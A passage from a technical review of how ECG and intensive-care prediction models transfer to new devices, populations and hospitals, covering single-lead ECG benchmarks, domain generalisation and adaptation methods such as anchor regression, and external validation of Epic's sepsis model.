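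| ECGFounder | 0.934 | 0.661 | 0.629 | 0.806 | 0.632 |
| MERL | 0.925 | 0.514 | 0.526 | 0.635 | 0.481 |
| RELAY | 0.915 | 0.763 | 0.784 | 0.876 | 0.815 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.911 | 0.521 | 0.532 | 0.612 | 0.572 |
| ST-MEM | 0.908 | 0.523 | 0.743 | 0.499 | 0.671 |
| ECGFM-KED | 0.899 | 0.540 | 0.510 | 0.413 | 0.493 |

With 12 leads, the models' scores are within 0.05 of each other. With lead I alone, they range from 0.509 (close to chance) to 0.763, and the model that scored highest with 12 leads scores lowest. In *TRACE*, ECGFounder's score fell little when two leads were missing, but here it falls by 0.27 when eleven are missing.

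Part of the loss is unavoidable, because the labels come from all 12 leads and some diagnoses are barely visible in lead I. Testing a network fine-tuned on lead I would show how much of it is, but the benchmark comparison does not include one. Other evidence suggests that training on the leads a device records avoids much of the loss. In a 2021 competition where teams knew the leads in advance, scores with two leads differed from scores with 12 by less than 2%. The competition covered only 30 conditions that doctors diagnose from the ECG itself.

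Filling the gaps with zeros explains some of the rest. A detached electrode also produces a flat line, so a network cannot tell a missing lead from a faulty one. In a smaller test on six rhythm and conduction diagnoses, a version of RELAY had an AUROC of 0.874 on lead I alone and 0.825 when the software added eleven flat leads. This comparison covers only one network design, but it changes nothing except the added leads, so it is stronger evidence than the differences between models in the table, which also vary in size and training data.

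The device recordings have labels only for heart rhythm and extra beats. ECG-JEPA and RELAY detected atrial fibrillation on the handheld device with AUROCs of 0.876 and 0.861, but no model exceeded an AUROC of 0.58 for premature beats from the upper chambers on the patch. Cardiologists recognise these beats largely by their timing, so RELAY may struggle partly because it ignores the order of its segments.

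Alert thresholds transferred much worse than rankings did. The researchers set each model's threshold to correctly clear 90% of hospital patients without atrial fibrillation, then applied it to the handheld recordings. Four of the seven existing models flagged almost everyone, and the other three caught at most 11% of cases. RELAY caught 98.7% but cleared only 41.4% of the recordings without atrial fibrillation. If 2% of users had the condition, about 3% of its alerts would be correct. Choosing the threshold using only lead I of the hospital recordings improved results, and ECG-JEPA then did better than RELAY, with 79.9% against 73.7% for the average of the shares of cases caught and non-cases cleared. RELAY therefore has an advantage at a fixed threshold only when the developer doesn't know which lead the device will record.

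### Shared data between pretraining and testing

RELAY's pretraining included unlabelled recordings from 10 of the 13 collections used in the hospital benchmarks, though not the test recordings. This leaked no diagnoses, as the researchers argue, but it did train the network on signals from those hospitals' machines. The benchmarks therefore do not measure how well it would do at an unfamiliar hospital.

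On lead I, RELAY ranked first on 14 of the 26 benchmarks from collections it had trained on. On the three benchmarks from new collections, it ranked first once, by 0.002, and trailed the best model by 0.037 and 0.055 on the other two. Three benchmarks are too few to measure the effect of overlap between training and test collections, especially because one concerns children and another heart ultrasound findings. Neither device collection was part of RELAY's pretraining, so overlap cannot explain its advantage on the two devices.

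*BenchECG and xECG* sets a stricter rule that models should not be pretrained on any dataset used for evaluation. It compares published foundation models with xECG, a new recurrent network, on ten tasks. After fine-tuning, all the foundation models scored within 0.008 AUROC of each other on the PTB-XL diagnoses, so this standard task no longer separates them.

The models differed much more in detecting sleep apnoea (pauses in breathing) from overnight recordings. The AUROC was 0.932 for xECG, 0.853 for a network of the same type without pretraining, and 0.702 for ST-MEM, the best of the other foundation models. Those other models process only ten seconds at a time, while apnoea shows up in slower changes. Pretraining helped xECG, but a network with a suitable design beat the older pretrained models even without it.

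### From one country to another

BenchECG also tests transfer between populations. Each model learned to estimate age from Brazilian ECGs and then estimated it for patients in China, Germany and the United States. Age has little diagnostic value here, but it is defined the same way everywhere, so differences in labelling cannot cause errors as they can with septic shock. ST-MEM had the lowest average error across the three countries, at 8.5 years. xECG's error increased the least from Brazil, by 1.8 years. Average error matters more to a hospital, because a model can have a small increase if its error was already large in Brazil.

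ST-MEM did well on a new population, but its score fell from 0.908 to 0.523 on lead I. Evidently, a model's robustness to a new population is only weak evidence that it will be robust to a new device.

The models transferred less well when predicting death. Developers fine-tuned them on Brazilian patients, 4.7% of whom died within five years, and tested them on American patients, 36% of whom died in that time. The concordance index, for which 0.5 is chance, fell for every model but stayed above 0.6. The benchmark includes no model trained on the American patients, so how much performance was lost in the transfer is unknown.

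Adding more countries to the pretraining data does not necessarily help. In *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models*, Khattak, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025) pretrained networks on 5.2 million ECGs from Boston, Nashville, Brazil and Shanghai, separately and together. They used contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to ECGs from the same patient and different features to ECGs from different patients.

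Pooled pretraining gave the best results when a small prediction network using these features was trained and tested on the same population. The average error in predicting age was 7.86 years, against 8.19 to 8.40 years for pretraining on one source. The researchers also trained the prediction network only on Boston patients and tested it elsewhere. In Brazil, the age error rose to 24 years, probably worse than guessing the average age for everyone, and the AUROC for recognising a patient's sex was 0.598.

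The network had already trained on unlabelled ECGs from the Brazilian target data, but this did not protect it from the distribution shift. A plot of its features showed separate clusters for each source, and the pattern within the Brazilian data suggested that recording equipment was the main cause. Contrastive learning can produce this separation because, when a training batch mixes hospitals, the network can tell many patients apart by their machines without learning anything about their hearts.

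Khattak and colleagues removed much of the shortcut by drawing each batch from a single source. The table shows the results for prediction networks trained on Boston patients.

| Test population | Age error, mixed batches | Age error, single-source batches | AUROC for sex, mixed | AUROC for sex, single-source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 24.00 years | 7.93 years | 0.598 | 0.927 |
| Shanghai | 14.47 years | 7.24 years | 0.652 | 0.935 |

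The improvement is large and has a plausible mechanism, but it concerns age and sex. Diagnoses that doctors define differently in each country would still be a problem. The shortcut may also matter less for RELAY, which is pretrained to predict hidden segments rather than to tell patients apart.

### Fine-tuning on a small sample

A developer with some labelled recordings from the new setting can fine-tune the model on them. In ADAPTOOD, Vavaroutas and colleagues first measure how far the new data lie from the old, then use the result to decide how much of the network to retrain. They call this measure uncertainty, although it is a distance between datasets and not a model's doubt about a patient. The software reduces each dataset to its main direction of variation and averages two distances, each divided by 10, into a score *D*. For a network with *L* layers, the number it retrains is

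*L* · [(1 − *D*) + e^(−α*D*)] / 2

where α sets how quickly the number falls. With ten layers and α = 1, a mild shift (*D* = 0.1) leads to retraining about nine layers, and a severe one (*D* = 0.9) only two or three. The paper's text describes the opposite, with more retraining for less familiar data. One of the distances, the Hellinger distance, also cannot exceed 1 in its usual form, so after the division it adds at most 0.05 to the score.

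Vavaroutas and colleagues took a network that had learned to detect atrial fibrillation from handheld recordings and fine-tuned it for five other tasks, in most cases on 100 or 1,000 examples. On each task, it was 1.3 to 6.0 percentage points more accurate than the strongest alternative. The 12.9-point gain in precision in the abstract is over a weaker alternative, and the gain over the strongest one on that task was 5.0 points.

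Much of ADAPTOOD's improvement may come from ordinary tuning. It tries ten combinations of optimiser and learning rate, while at least some of the alternatives used fixed settings. On one ECG collection, accuracy was 92.2% with this search and 88.2% without it, against 87.5% for the best alternative. No experiment kept the search but fixed the number of retrained layers, so the benefit of measuring the shift remains unknown. Two tasks were to distinguish adults from newborns, one using ECGs and the other using pulse waves measured at the skin by a light sensor. Heart rate alone can largely separate these groups, so the 97.5% accuracy on pulse waves is weak evidence that a heart-rhythm model can transfer between types of signal.

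ADAPTOOD needs labels from the new setting. UNSW (2026) describes ECG-Adapt, which instead adjusts to unlabelled recordings by repeatedly checking and correcting its early predictions.

### Tests on people using the devices

Prospective tests, in which researchers recruit people and record them with the device itself, avoid the doubts about hospital lead I. These tests are hard to arrange for structural heart disease, such as a damaged valve, because each participant needs a heart ultrasound. *Wearable-Echo-FM* (2026) identifies the shortage of ultrasound labels as the main obstacle to developing models for wearables.

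Cardiac Rhythm News' *AI helps smartwatch ECG sensors to detect structural heart disease* describes a model that was trained on a single lead from more than 266,000 hospital ECGs and accounted for the random noise of a watch. *An integrated algorithm for single lead electrocardiogram signal analysis using deep learning* cites a model for detecting weakly pumping hearts whose AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.87 after training with simulated noise of this kind, though it is unclear whether the test used any real device recordings.

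The team then recruited 600 adults, who each recorded a 30-second ECG with a watch. Eastern Eye reports that the model identified 86% of those with structural heart disease and was 99% accurate in ruling it out. If the 99% is the share of people with negative results who did not have the disease, it could come with many false alarms. Suppose 5% of those tested have the disease, and the model misses 14% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the others. It would still be right about 99% of the people it cleared, but only 18% of its alerts would be correct. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in the Wearable Electrocardiogram* recommends that researchers report PPV and false-alarm rates as well as AUROC.

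A watch's reported accuracy also depends on how researchers treat recordings it cannot classify. *Accounting for inconclusive results and repeated testing* finds that studies of atrial fibrillation usually leave these out, which inflates the results. If a device gives no answer for 100 of 1,000 recordings and correctly classifies 855 of the other 900, its accuracy is 95% without those 100 and 85.5% with them. *Comparative analysis of 6-lead and single-lead consumer-grade electrocardiograms*, the full paper on the comparison by Kim and Park, counted the watch's five unreadable recordings as errors. These were only 1% of the total, but a model for home use must also handle recordings that people make without supervision.

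## Experiments on training and adapting models for new hospitals

In the retrospective tests, hospital-record models usually lost accuracy when applied to a new hospital. Developers can try to reduce this drop through domain generalisation, which means training a model on several hospitals so that it will work at one that supplied no data. They can also use domain adaptation, which means adjusting a model with some data from the new hospital. Both methods need to outperform pooling, which combines all the training data and minimises the average error regardless of which hospital each patient came from.

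### Early comparisons with pooling

Two studies from 2022 and 2023 found that specialized training methods did little better than training on pooled data. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, treated periods at one hospital as separate hospitals, dividing MIMIC-IV intensive-care patients into four groups by year of admission, from 2008–2010 to 2017–2019. Feedforward networks, without recurrent or convolutional layers, predicted death, a long stay, sepsis and mechanical ventilation from data available four hours after admission. The largest drop in AUROC was 0.090, for sepsis predictions in 2017–2019 by networks trained on 2008–2010 data. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, that meant about one more missed case.

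The team then trained networks on records from 2008–2016 with several methods and tested them on records from 2017–2019. Some methods push the network's internal features to have the same distribution in every period. Invariant risk minimisation trains the network to learn features for which the same final layer works best in every period. GroupDRO gives extra weight to the period with the largest errors. The team also trained some networks on 100 to 1,500 records from 2017–2019 without outcomes.

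None of these methods made the networks more robust than pooling did. Guo and colleagues report AUROC differences between −0.003 and 0.050. The 0.050 difference is probably a case where one method did worse than pooling, because an improvement that large would have matched the biggest gain from six more years of training data (0.049). When the team tuned each method's strength on validation data, the best settings were usually too weak to affect training much, and stronger settings did not help. However, networks trained on data from 2017–2019 itself beat the pooled networks by up to 0.071.

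Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues tested how well models transfer between hospitals in the 2023 preprint *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, which *Critical Care Medicine* published in 2024 under another title. They harmonised 334,812 stays from four intensive-care databases (Amsterdam, eICU, MIMIC-IV and the Swiss HiRID) and trained GRU networks to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis. AUROC fell by 0.210 when a kidney injury model trained on the Amsterdam data was tested on eICU. Networks trained on three databases and tested on the fourth often did about as well as the best network trained on any one of the three, and a hospital could not have known in advance which single-database network would be best.

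The table shows the AUROC for kidney injury on each database for models trained on the other three. CORAL matches the averages and correlations of the network's features between databases. VREx, Fishr and MLDG are other methods that favour relationships found in all the databases.

| Training method | Amsterdam | HiRID | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
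| CORAL | 0.851 | 0.713 | 0.723 | 0.822 |
| VREx | 0.802 | 0.754 | 0.656 | 0.746 |
| Fishr | 0.699 | 0.730 | 0.636 | 0.696 |
| MLDG | 0.840 | 0.682 | 0.743 | 0.825 |
| GroupDRO | 0.856 | 0.686 | 0.815 | 0.833 |

VREx recovered about half of the loss at HiRID, where a local network scored 0.826, but did much worse than pooling everywhere else. A developer with no HiRID data could not have known to use VREx there. GroupDRO was the only method that was never significantly worse than pooling. Averaged over all three outcomes and four databases, its AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.786 for pooling.

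Three training databases may be too few for a method to tell which relationships hold everywhere. But adding hospitals also improves training on pooled data. Rockenschaub and colleagues cite earlier eICU studies in which ordinary networks transferred well between American regions, perhaps because the database's 208 hospitals include one similar to almost any other hospital.

Matching features between hospitals can also remove real information. In this study, 15.8% of the eligible Amsterdam patients died in intensive care, compared with 5.5% in eICU. Features that reflect the risk of death should therefore be distributed differently in the two databases, and forcing them to match would distort them.

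### Anchor regression

A later study, *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2026), found small but more consistent gains with a method based on causal reasoning. It starts with the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. This effect should be much the same in every hospital. Vasopressor use is also associated with a higher risk of death, because doctors give these drugs to very sick patients, but the strength of that association depends on how readily a hospital prescribes them.

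Suppose one hospital gives vasopressors early and another only as a last resort. A model that treats the drug as a sign of danger will overestimate risk at the first hospital and underestimate it at the second. Its average error then differs between hospitals, and anchor regression penalises exactly that. For a linear model with weights β, it solves

minimise over β: Σₑ [ Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *X*ᵢβ)² + (γ − 1) · (1/*n*ₑ) · (Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *X*ᵢβ))² ]

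The outer sum runs over the training databases *e*, and the inner sums run over the *n*ₑ observations in each. The anchor is the variable that identifies the database. With γ = 1 the second term disappears, leaving ordinary least squares on the pooled data.

Dividing by *n*ₑ makes the role of γ clearer. The loss per observation in a database equals

variance of the errors + γ · (average error)²

Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each of two databases and average +0.2 in one and −0.2 in the other. Its ordinary loss is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. A second model has no average error in either database but a standard deviation of 0.56, so its loss is 0.31, and training on the pooled data would favor the first model. With γ = 4, the first model's loss rises to 0.25 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.41, so the second model is favored instead. The first model would also have an ordinary loss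 of 0.41 at a new hospital where its average error was 0.4, twice as large as in training. A larger γ therefore prepares the model for hospitals that differ in the same ways as the training hospitals, but by more.

For linear models, a theorem guarantees the best worst-case error over such shifts, provided that the differences between hospitals are linear in the anchor. Londschien and colleagues also developed anchor boosting, which replaces *X*ᵢβ with a sum of decision trees but has no comparable guarantee. But trees predict constant values outside the range of their training data, so an unusual patient cannot produce an absurdly large prediction.

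The study covers nine databases from three continents, with 400,000 patients and ten million observations. The models received 100 to 200 summary features, such as the average and trend of each measurement over recent hours. They predicted circulatory failure within 8 hours, acute kidney injury within 48 hours, and the logarithms of future lactate and creatinine levels. For each of six core databases, the team tested models trained on the other five. The remaining three databases differ most, so the main experiments used them only for testing: a group of Chicago hospitals with sparser data, a children's hospital in China, and patients with suspected infection at a Chinese hospital.

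For creatinine, anchor boosting reduced the mean squared error by around 1% in eICU, HiRID, MIMIC-III and the Chicago data, and by around 3% in the children's hospital. Linear anchor regression gave gains of 1% to 3% in an Austrian database (SICdb) and the two Chinese ones. For kidney injury, boosting improved the AUPRC by about 1% in some databases and 4% in the children's hospital, but did not improve it in the others.

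Percentages understate these gains, because extra data improve such models slowly. The researchers therefore also estimated how many local patients a purely local model would need to match the external one. For creatinine in MIMIC-III, matching the best anchor boosting model took about twice as many local patients as matching the ordinary model. Linear anchor regression also roughly doubled the number needed for eICU, SICdb and the patients with suspected infection.

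A hospital may not obtain the full gain, because it has to choose γ without knowing how much its data differ from the training data. The researchers left out one training database at a time and picked the γ that worked best on it. This usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which suited the core databases but was too small for the three unusual ones. In theory, γ should be chosen from the expected size of the shift, but the best value also depended on the ordinary penalty on large weights. In the linear models, making that penalty ten times stronger made the best γ about ten times smaller.

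The causal explanation is also less certain than the gains. The theory requires an anchor that the patient's condition does not influence, yet the method helped when the researchers used diagnosis codes, which hospitals usually assign at the end of a stay, and when they treated each patient as a separate anchor. They conclude that anchor regression tolerates violations of its assumptions. Alternatively, part of the benefit may come from restraining the model in a general way, which would also fit the trade-off with the ordinary penalty.

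### Three regimes of local data

Once a hospital has some patients with known outcomes, it can refit the external model. For linear models, Londschien and colleagues solve

minimise over β: Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *X*ᵢβ)² + α · ‖β − β(source)‖²

where the sum covers only local observations and β(source) holds the external model's weights. The second term pulls the new weights towards the old ones. As local observations accumulate, the first term grows and the pull matters less.

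One way to adapt boosted trees to a new hospital is to keep every split and change only the values at the ends of the branches. Each new value is *d* times the old one plus (1 − *d*) times the value that best fits the local patients. For example, if the old value is 0.10, the local patients suggest 0.30 and *d* is 0.8, the new value is 0.14. If no local patients reach the end of a branch, its old value stays. This method limits how much the model can change, which is useful when there are few local patients but a drawback when there are many.

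The researchers drew samples of 25, 35, 50 and more patients from each target database, repeated this 20 times, and compared the external model, the refitted model and a purely local one. Three regimes appeared:

1. With very few local patients, the unchanged external model is best.
2. With more, refitting the external model is best.
3. With many, a model trained only on local data is best, and the external data add nothing.

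For five of the six core databases, the external data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they stopped helping once a hospital had data from about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. Some of the higher figures are extrapolated from the fitted curves beyond the available data. The Amsterdam database, for example, has only about 20,000 patients.

At the children's hospital, models trained on fewer than 100 local patients matched the external models for creatinine. The patients' average age is under one year, and their typical creatinine level is a little over half that in the core databases. A model trained on adults therefore starts from the wrong baseline, which a small local sample corrects. Anchor boosting had its largest percentage gain at this hospital, but the gain was equivalent to adding only a few local patients, so collecting a hundred local outcomes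 would have been more useful.

*Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (Burger, Sergeev and colleagues, 2024) reports results that fit this pattern. It compares boosted trees trained on one database with trees trained on all the databases, including the one used for testing. Pooling lowered the AUROC in all eight tests on the two largest databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU, but raised it in 11 of 12 tests on the three smaller European databases. In the two Chinese databases, which are also small but differ more, pooling lowered the AUROC in five of six tests. The AUROC for circulatory failure in the children's hospital fell from 0.968 to 0.921, so adding very different patients can reduce performance even when the training data still include local patients.

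### From trees to deep networks

Anchor regression and boosting use summaries of a patient's history, so their gains may not carry over to networks that process the time series directly. VREx, which is also designed to even out performance between databases, gave erratic results with GRUs. Neither study applied the anchor penalty to a deep network.

However, using boosted trees does not necessarily reduce accuracy. Burger and colleagues compared them with four kinds of network (a GRU, a transformer, and the newer Mamba and xLSTM). When training and test patients came from the same database, trees with summary features had a higher AUROC than all four networks in 23 of 26 tests.

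The boundaries between the regimes probably depend on the type of model. A deep network has many more weights to learn, so one trained only on local data should need more patients before it can do without external data. Jagd, DeVries and Winther (2025), in *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, tested this with a transformer that learned to forecast measurements from two pooled databases and was then fine-tuned to predict death in a third. The table gives the AUPRC with the two MIMIC databases used for pretraining and eICU as the target.

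| Local stays used | Pretrained, all layers tuned | Pretrained, final layer tuned | Trained only on local stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.284 | 0.254 | 0.209 |
| 5,000 | 0.339 | 0.291 | 0.301 |
| 9,000 | 0.352 | 0.295 | 0.316 |

Pretraining still helped with 9,000 local stays. Tuning only the final layer beat local training at 1,000 stays but not at 5,000, where it left the network too little freedom to adjust. With MIMIC-IV as the target, full tuning had almost no advantage left at 9,000 stays (0.388 against 0.384). The eICU results are better evidence about new hospitals than the MIMIC-III results that Jagd and colleagues emphasise. Pretraining helped most on MIMIC-III, but the pretraining data for that test included MIMIC-IV, which comes from the same hospital.

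### Pretraining on many hospitals

The largest effort of this kind is ICareFM, a foundation model described in *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* (Burger, Chopard and colleagues, 2025). It was trained on 650,000 stays and over a billion measurements from the United States, Europe and China. It is pretrained on the time until future events in the records, so it needs no separate labels for each disease. In the paper's experiments, it consistently outperformed conventional models and other foundation models, including at hospitals that supplied no training data and on tasks it had not been trained for.

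Londschien and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that paper, describe its finding on scale as a square-root law, in which quadrupling the external data improves performance at a new hospital about as much as doubling the local data. They also report that the pretrained network was worth data from several thousand local patients at a new hospital, which is similar to the result for their own tree-based models.

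Under this law, matching twice as many local patients takes four times as many external stays. If 650,000 external stays are as useful as 5,000 local patients, matching 10,000 local patients would take 2.6 million stays, far more than the public databases contain. A hospital that already has 5,000 labelled patients could reach the same level by collecting 5,000 more. External data are therefore most useful to hospitals that are small or new to electronic records. The law summarizes one group's experiments, and Jagd and colleagues noted in 2025 that neither the model nor its code was publicly available.

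The *PULSE-ICU* network did poorly on external datasets before retraining, which shows the limits of pretraining on one hospital. It learned by predicting hidden events and values in 57,726 Boston stays, where it could use 951 variables and an average stay contained 154 of them. Much of this input was missing from the versions of HiRID and eICU used to test it, which had only 38 and 47 variables, with 24 or 25 in an average stay.

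*PULSE-ICU* reports that a small amount of fine-tuning substantially improved performance on the external datasets. In a separate test on the Boston data, the researchers restricted the network to 72 common variables, and it recovered much of its performance after fine-tuning on 1% of the labelled stays, fewer than 600. This test isolates the effect of missing variables because the patients and the hospital stayed the same. These results suggest that a pretrained network can be a good starting point for a new hospital even when its predictions before fine-tuning are poor.

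Pretraining may also help with changes over time. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (2023), the same group's follow-up to its 2022 study, found that pretraining on unlabelled health records made networks more robust to these changes.

### Differences in sampling patterns

More recent methods address particular causes of the loss instead of shift in general. In *Domain Generalization Under Sampling Pattern Shifts in Irregular Time Series*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied changes in when and how often measurements are taken. They first isolated the problem with smartphone recordings of six everyday activities, always keeping 20% of the readings and changing only which ones they kept. A convolutional network trained on randomly timed readings was 79.9% accurate on similar data but 54.1% accurate when each sensor channel had its own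 sampling pattern.

Another experiment gave each activity its own sampling pattern during training and then swapped the patterns in the test data. The networks tended to predict the activity that had been paired with the pattern in training instead of the one in the signal. Existing generalisation methods barely helped, because they rely on relationships that hold in every training source, and the misleading link between pattern and activity held in all of them. The same could happen in medicine if all the training hospitals test sick patients more often and the new hospital tests everyone on a fixed schedule.

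Discarding the timing would waste information, since in eICU it predicted death even without any measured values. The team's method, PRISM, keeps it but discourages the network from depending on it. One encoder learns to fill in hidden values, and another learns to reproduce the pattern of measurements. The software then makes four versions of each patient's record with different readings removed, and trains the combined network on the version with the highest loss:

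max over *k* = 1, …, 4 of Loss(*F*(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾), *y*)

This resembles adversarial training, but the software picks the worst of four random changes instead of searching for the most damaging one.

The team tested mortality prediction on each of four American regions in eICU after training on the other three. The average AUROC was 0.797 for pooling, 0.803 for the best of 12 existing generalisation methods, and 0.825 for PRISM. Eight of the 12 existing methods did worse than pooling, much as in the earlier studies.

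Most of PRISM's gain on hospital data came from pretraining. Adding the two pretrained encoders to the pooled network raised its AUROC to 0.819, while the varied records and worst-case training together added only 0.006. On the smartphone data, the varied records contributed most. The comparison therefore supports pretraining more than the special treatment of sampling patterns. It includes no results from locally trained networks, so it cannot show how much of the regional loss PRISM removed.

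### Known drug effects as constraints

Medical knowledge can correct a relationship that hospital records distort. In *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models*, Xu, Konz and colleagues (2026) built PhysioWorld, a network that forecasts vital signs under a given course of treatment rather than the risk of an outcome. They supplied 70 rules about 28 drugs, each specifying only whether a drug raises or lowers one vital sign.

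The network makes each forecast twice, once with the recorded doses and once with the doses of those drugs set to zero. The difference is its estimate of what the drugs do. If the estimated effect *y* on a vital sign has the wrong direction, the software replaces it with zero:

corrected effect = σ · max(σ · *y*, 0)

where σ is +1 if the drugs raise the vital sign and −1 if they lower it. If the network estimates that a vasopressor lowers blood pressure by 4 units, the corrected effect is 0. An estimated rise of 3 stays as it is. When active drugs work in opposite directions, the software leaves the estimate alone.

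Xu and colleagues trained models on patients who received low doses of a drug class and tested them on patients who received high doses, and the reverse. For vasopressors in MIMIC-IV, PhysioWorld's typical error, averaged over nine vital signs, was 9.42, compared with 11.15 for the same network without the rules and 10.83 for repeating the last reading. Across five kinds of shift, PhysioWorld's error was 8% to 12% lower than that of the best outside method.

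The rules themselves caused most of the improvement. On a skill score where 0 means no better than repeating the last reading, the network scored 0.198 with the correct rules, 0.053 without rules and −0.058 with the direction of every rule reversed. When the researchers estimated the directions from hospital records instead, only 48% agreed with pharmacology, and the network scored 0.005. This directly supports the vasopressor argument behind anchor regression, because the researchers could not reliably tell from the records alone even whether a drug raises or lowers a vital sign.

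A simpler correction, which applied the rules only to the final forecast, already reduced the vasopressor error to 9.65. The tests also split patients within each database instead of moving a trained model to another hospital. The approach is promising for differences in treatment policy, but it does not address differences in equipment or testing. It is also unclear whether better forecasts of vital signs would make risk scores more reliable.

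### Adaptation without local outcomes

A new hospital often has plenty of patient records before their outcomes are known. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare*, use such unlabelled records to adapt a network. Their method, ExtraCare, splits the network's representation of a patient into a part that predicts the outcome and a part that identifies where or when the record originated. It trains the predictive part to be similar across the source and target data, and requires the two parts to be orthogonal so that information about the hospital collects in the second part.

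The inputs were diagnosis codes from successive visits, not vital signs or laboratory results. For eICU, the source data came from the Northeast and South, and the target data came from the West and Midwest. For OCHIN, a collection of records from American health facilities, the source data ended in 2021 and the target data came from later patients. The table shows the AUROC for predicting heart failure.

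| Training | eICU, new regions | OCHIN, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Source data only | 0.845 | 0.914 |
| Best existing adaptation method | 0.898 | 0.951 |
| ExtraCare | 0.919 | 0.955 |
| Labelled target data | 0.925 | 0.972 |

ExtraCare closed 92% of the gap between source-only and local training in eICU, and 70% in OCHIN. All eight existing methods also beat the source-only network. Guo and colleagues found no benefit from unlabelled records, but the tasks differ in ways that favour adaptation here. Diagnosis codes depend heavily on how staff document care, which may be why the regional gap was 0.08 even though networks using measurements had transferred well between the same regions. Matching can also safely remove differences in documentation. Guo and colleagues supplied at most 1,500 unlabelled records, whereas Hu and colleagues appear to have used the whole target group's records,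 including those of the test patients.

The eICU result also covers only the 9,408 patients with more than one recorded visit. The method assumes pure covariate shift, which a hospital cannot verify without outcome data. If that assumption fails, for example because the hospital changed its troponin assay, matching the records can hide the problem.

### Choosing a remedy by the amount of local data

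The number of local patients with known outcomes is the best guide to which remedy to try, although the table's cutoffs are approximate and come from intensive care.

| Local data | Best-supported remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| No records | A model trained on many varied hospitals | Wrong probabilities, with no way to detect them |
| Records without outcomes | The same model; matching methods only as an experiment | Hidden changes in what a record implies |
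| About 100 to 10,000 patients with outcomes | Refitting or fine-tuning an external model | Overfitting at the lower end |
| More than 10,000 to 50,000 patients with outcomes | Training on local data | Changes over time at the same hospital |

When no local data are available, the variety of the training hospitals matters more than the training method. Adding an anchor penalty with a modest γ is reasonable for linear models and trees, since it takes little compute and sometimes helps. For deep networks, there is stronger evidence for pretraining on several databases than for general-purpose generalisation methods.

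Having even a small number of patient outcomes from the new hospital changes which adaptation method to choose. Rockenschaub and colleagues found that pooled networks often overestimated risk at a new hospital. Correcting this can require estimating only two numbers, a calibration intercept and slope, which a hospital can do long before it has enough patients to retrain a network. Changing the final layer or the values in a set of decision trees needs more patients, and retraining every layer needs even more.

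How unusual a hospital is can matter as much as its size. A children's unit may do better with a model trained on 100 of its own patients than with one trained on hundreds of thousands of adults, while a general adult unit might need several thousand of its own patients to match that larger model. Where local data were plentiful, the septic shock network of Tan and colleagues did better in Amsterdam without the added Boston data.

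Patient counts can also be misleading when the outcome is rare. A thousand patients with a 5% event rate provide only 50 events, and the hospital has to keep some of those for testing. To see which model works best with the amount of data it has, the hospital can repeat the comparison of Londschien and colleagues on its own records. It would fit the local and refitted models to growing samples, then test both and the unchanged external model on the same held-out patients.

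## Observed performance of deployed sepsis alerts

The models in those experiments worked on stored records, but sepsis alerts have scored hospital patients during treatment for years, so researchers can compare the scores with what happened next. The most widely used is the Epic Sepsis Model, part of Epic's records software. Version 1, released in 2018, is a penalised logistic regression, and version 2, released in 2022, uses boosted trees, so neither is a deep network. Sepsis Watch, from Duke University in North Carolina, is a recurrent neural network.

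### Version 1 and clinicians' suspicions

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 1 of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of them with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and 12% of those patients had sepsis. These figures imply that it caught about a third of the sepsis cases, compared with nearly a fifth if the same number of patients had been picked at random.

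Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic's developers counted stays billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary between hospitals and departments. They also dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition had little clinical meaning, though he did not call its analysis wrong. Much of the fall to 0.63 may therefore come from the change in label and timing rather than from differences between Michigan's patients and the patients in Epic's training data.

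Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input, and antibiotics reflect what doctors already suspect. A later Michigan study of 77,000 adults measured how much the model depended on such clues. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.87 for predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 for those made before anyone ordered a blood culture. Any model would do somewhat worse with less data, so not all of the drop is evidence that the model relied on doctors' suspicions. Still, 0.53 is close to chance, and a warning would be most useful before the first culture.

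### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic trained version 2 of its sepsis model on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. Hospitals can tune the model on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had tuned the model before switching it on. For each health system, they found the score threshold that would have caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

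| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV at that score | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
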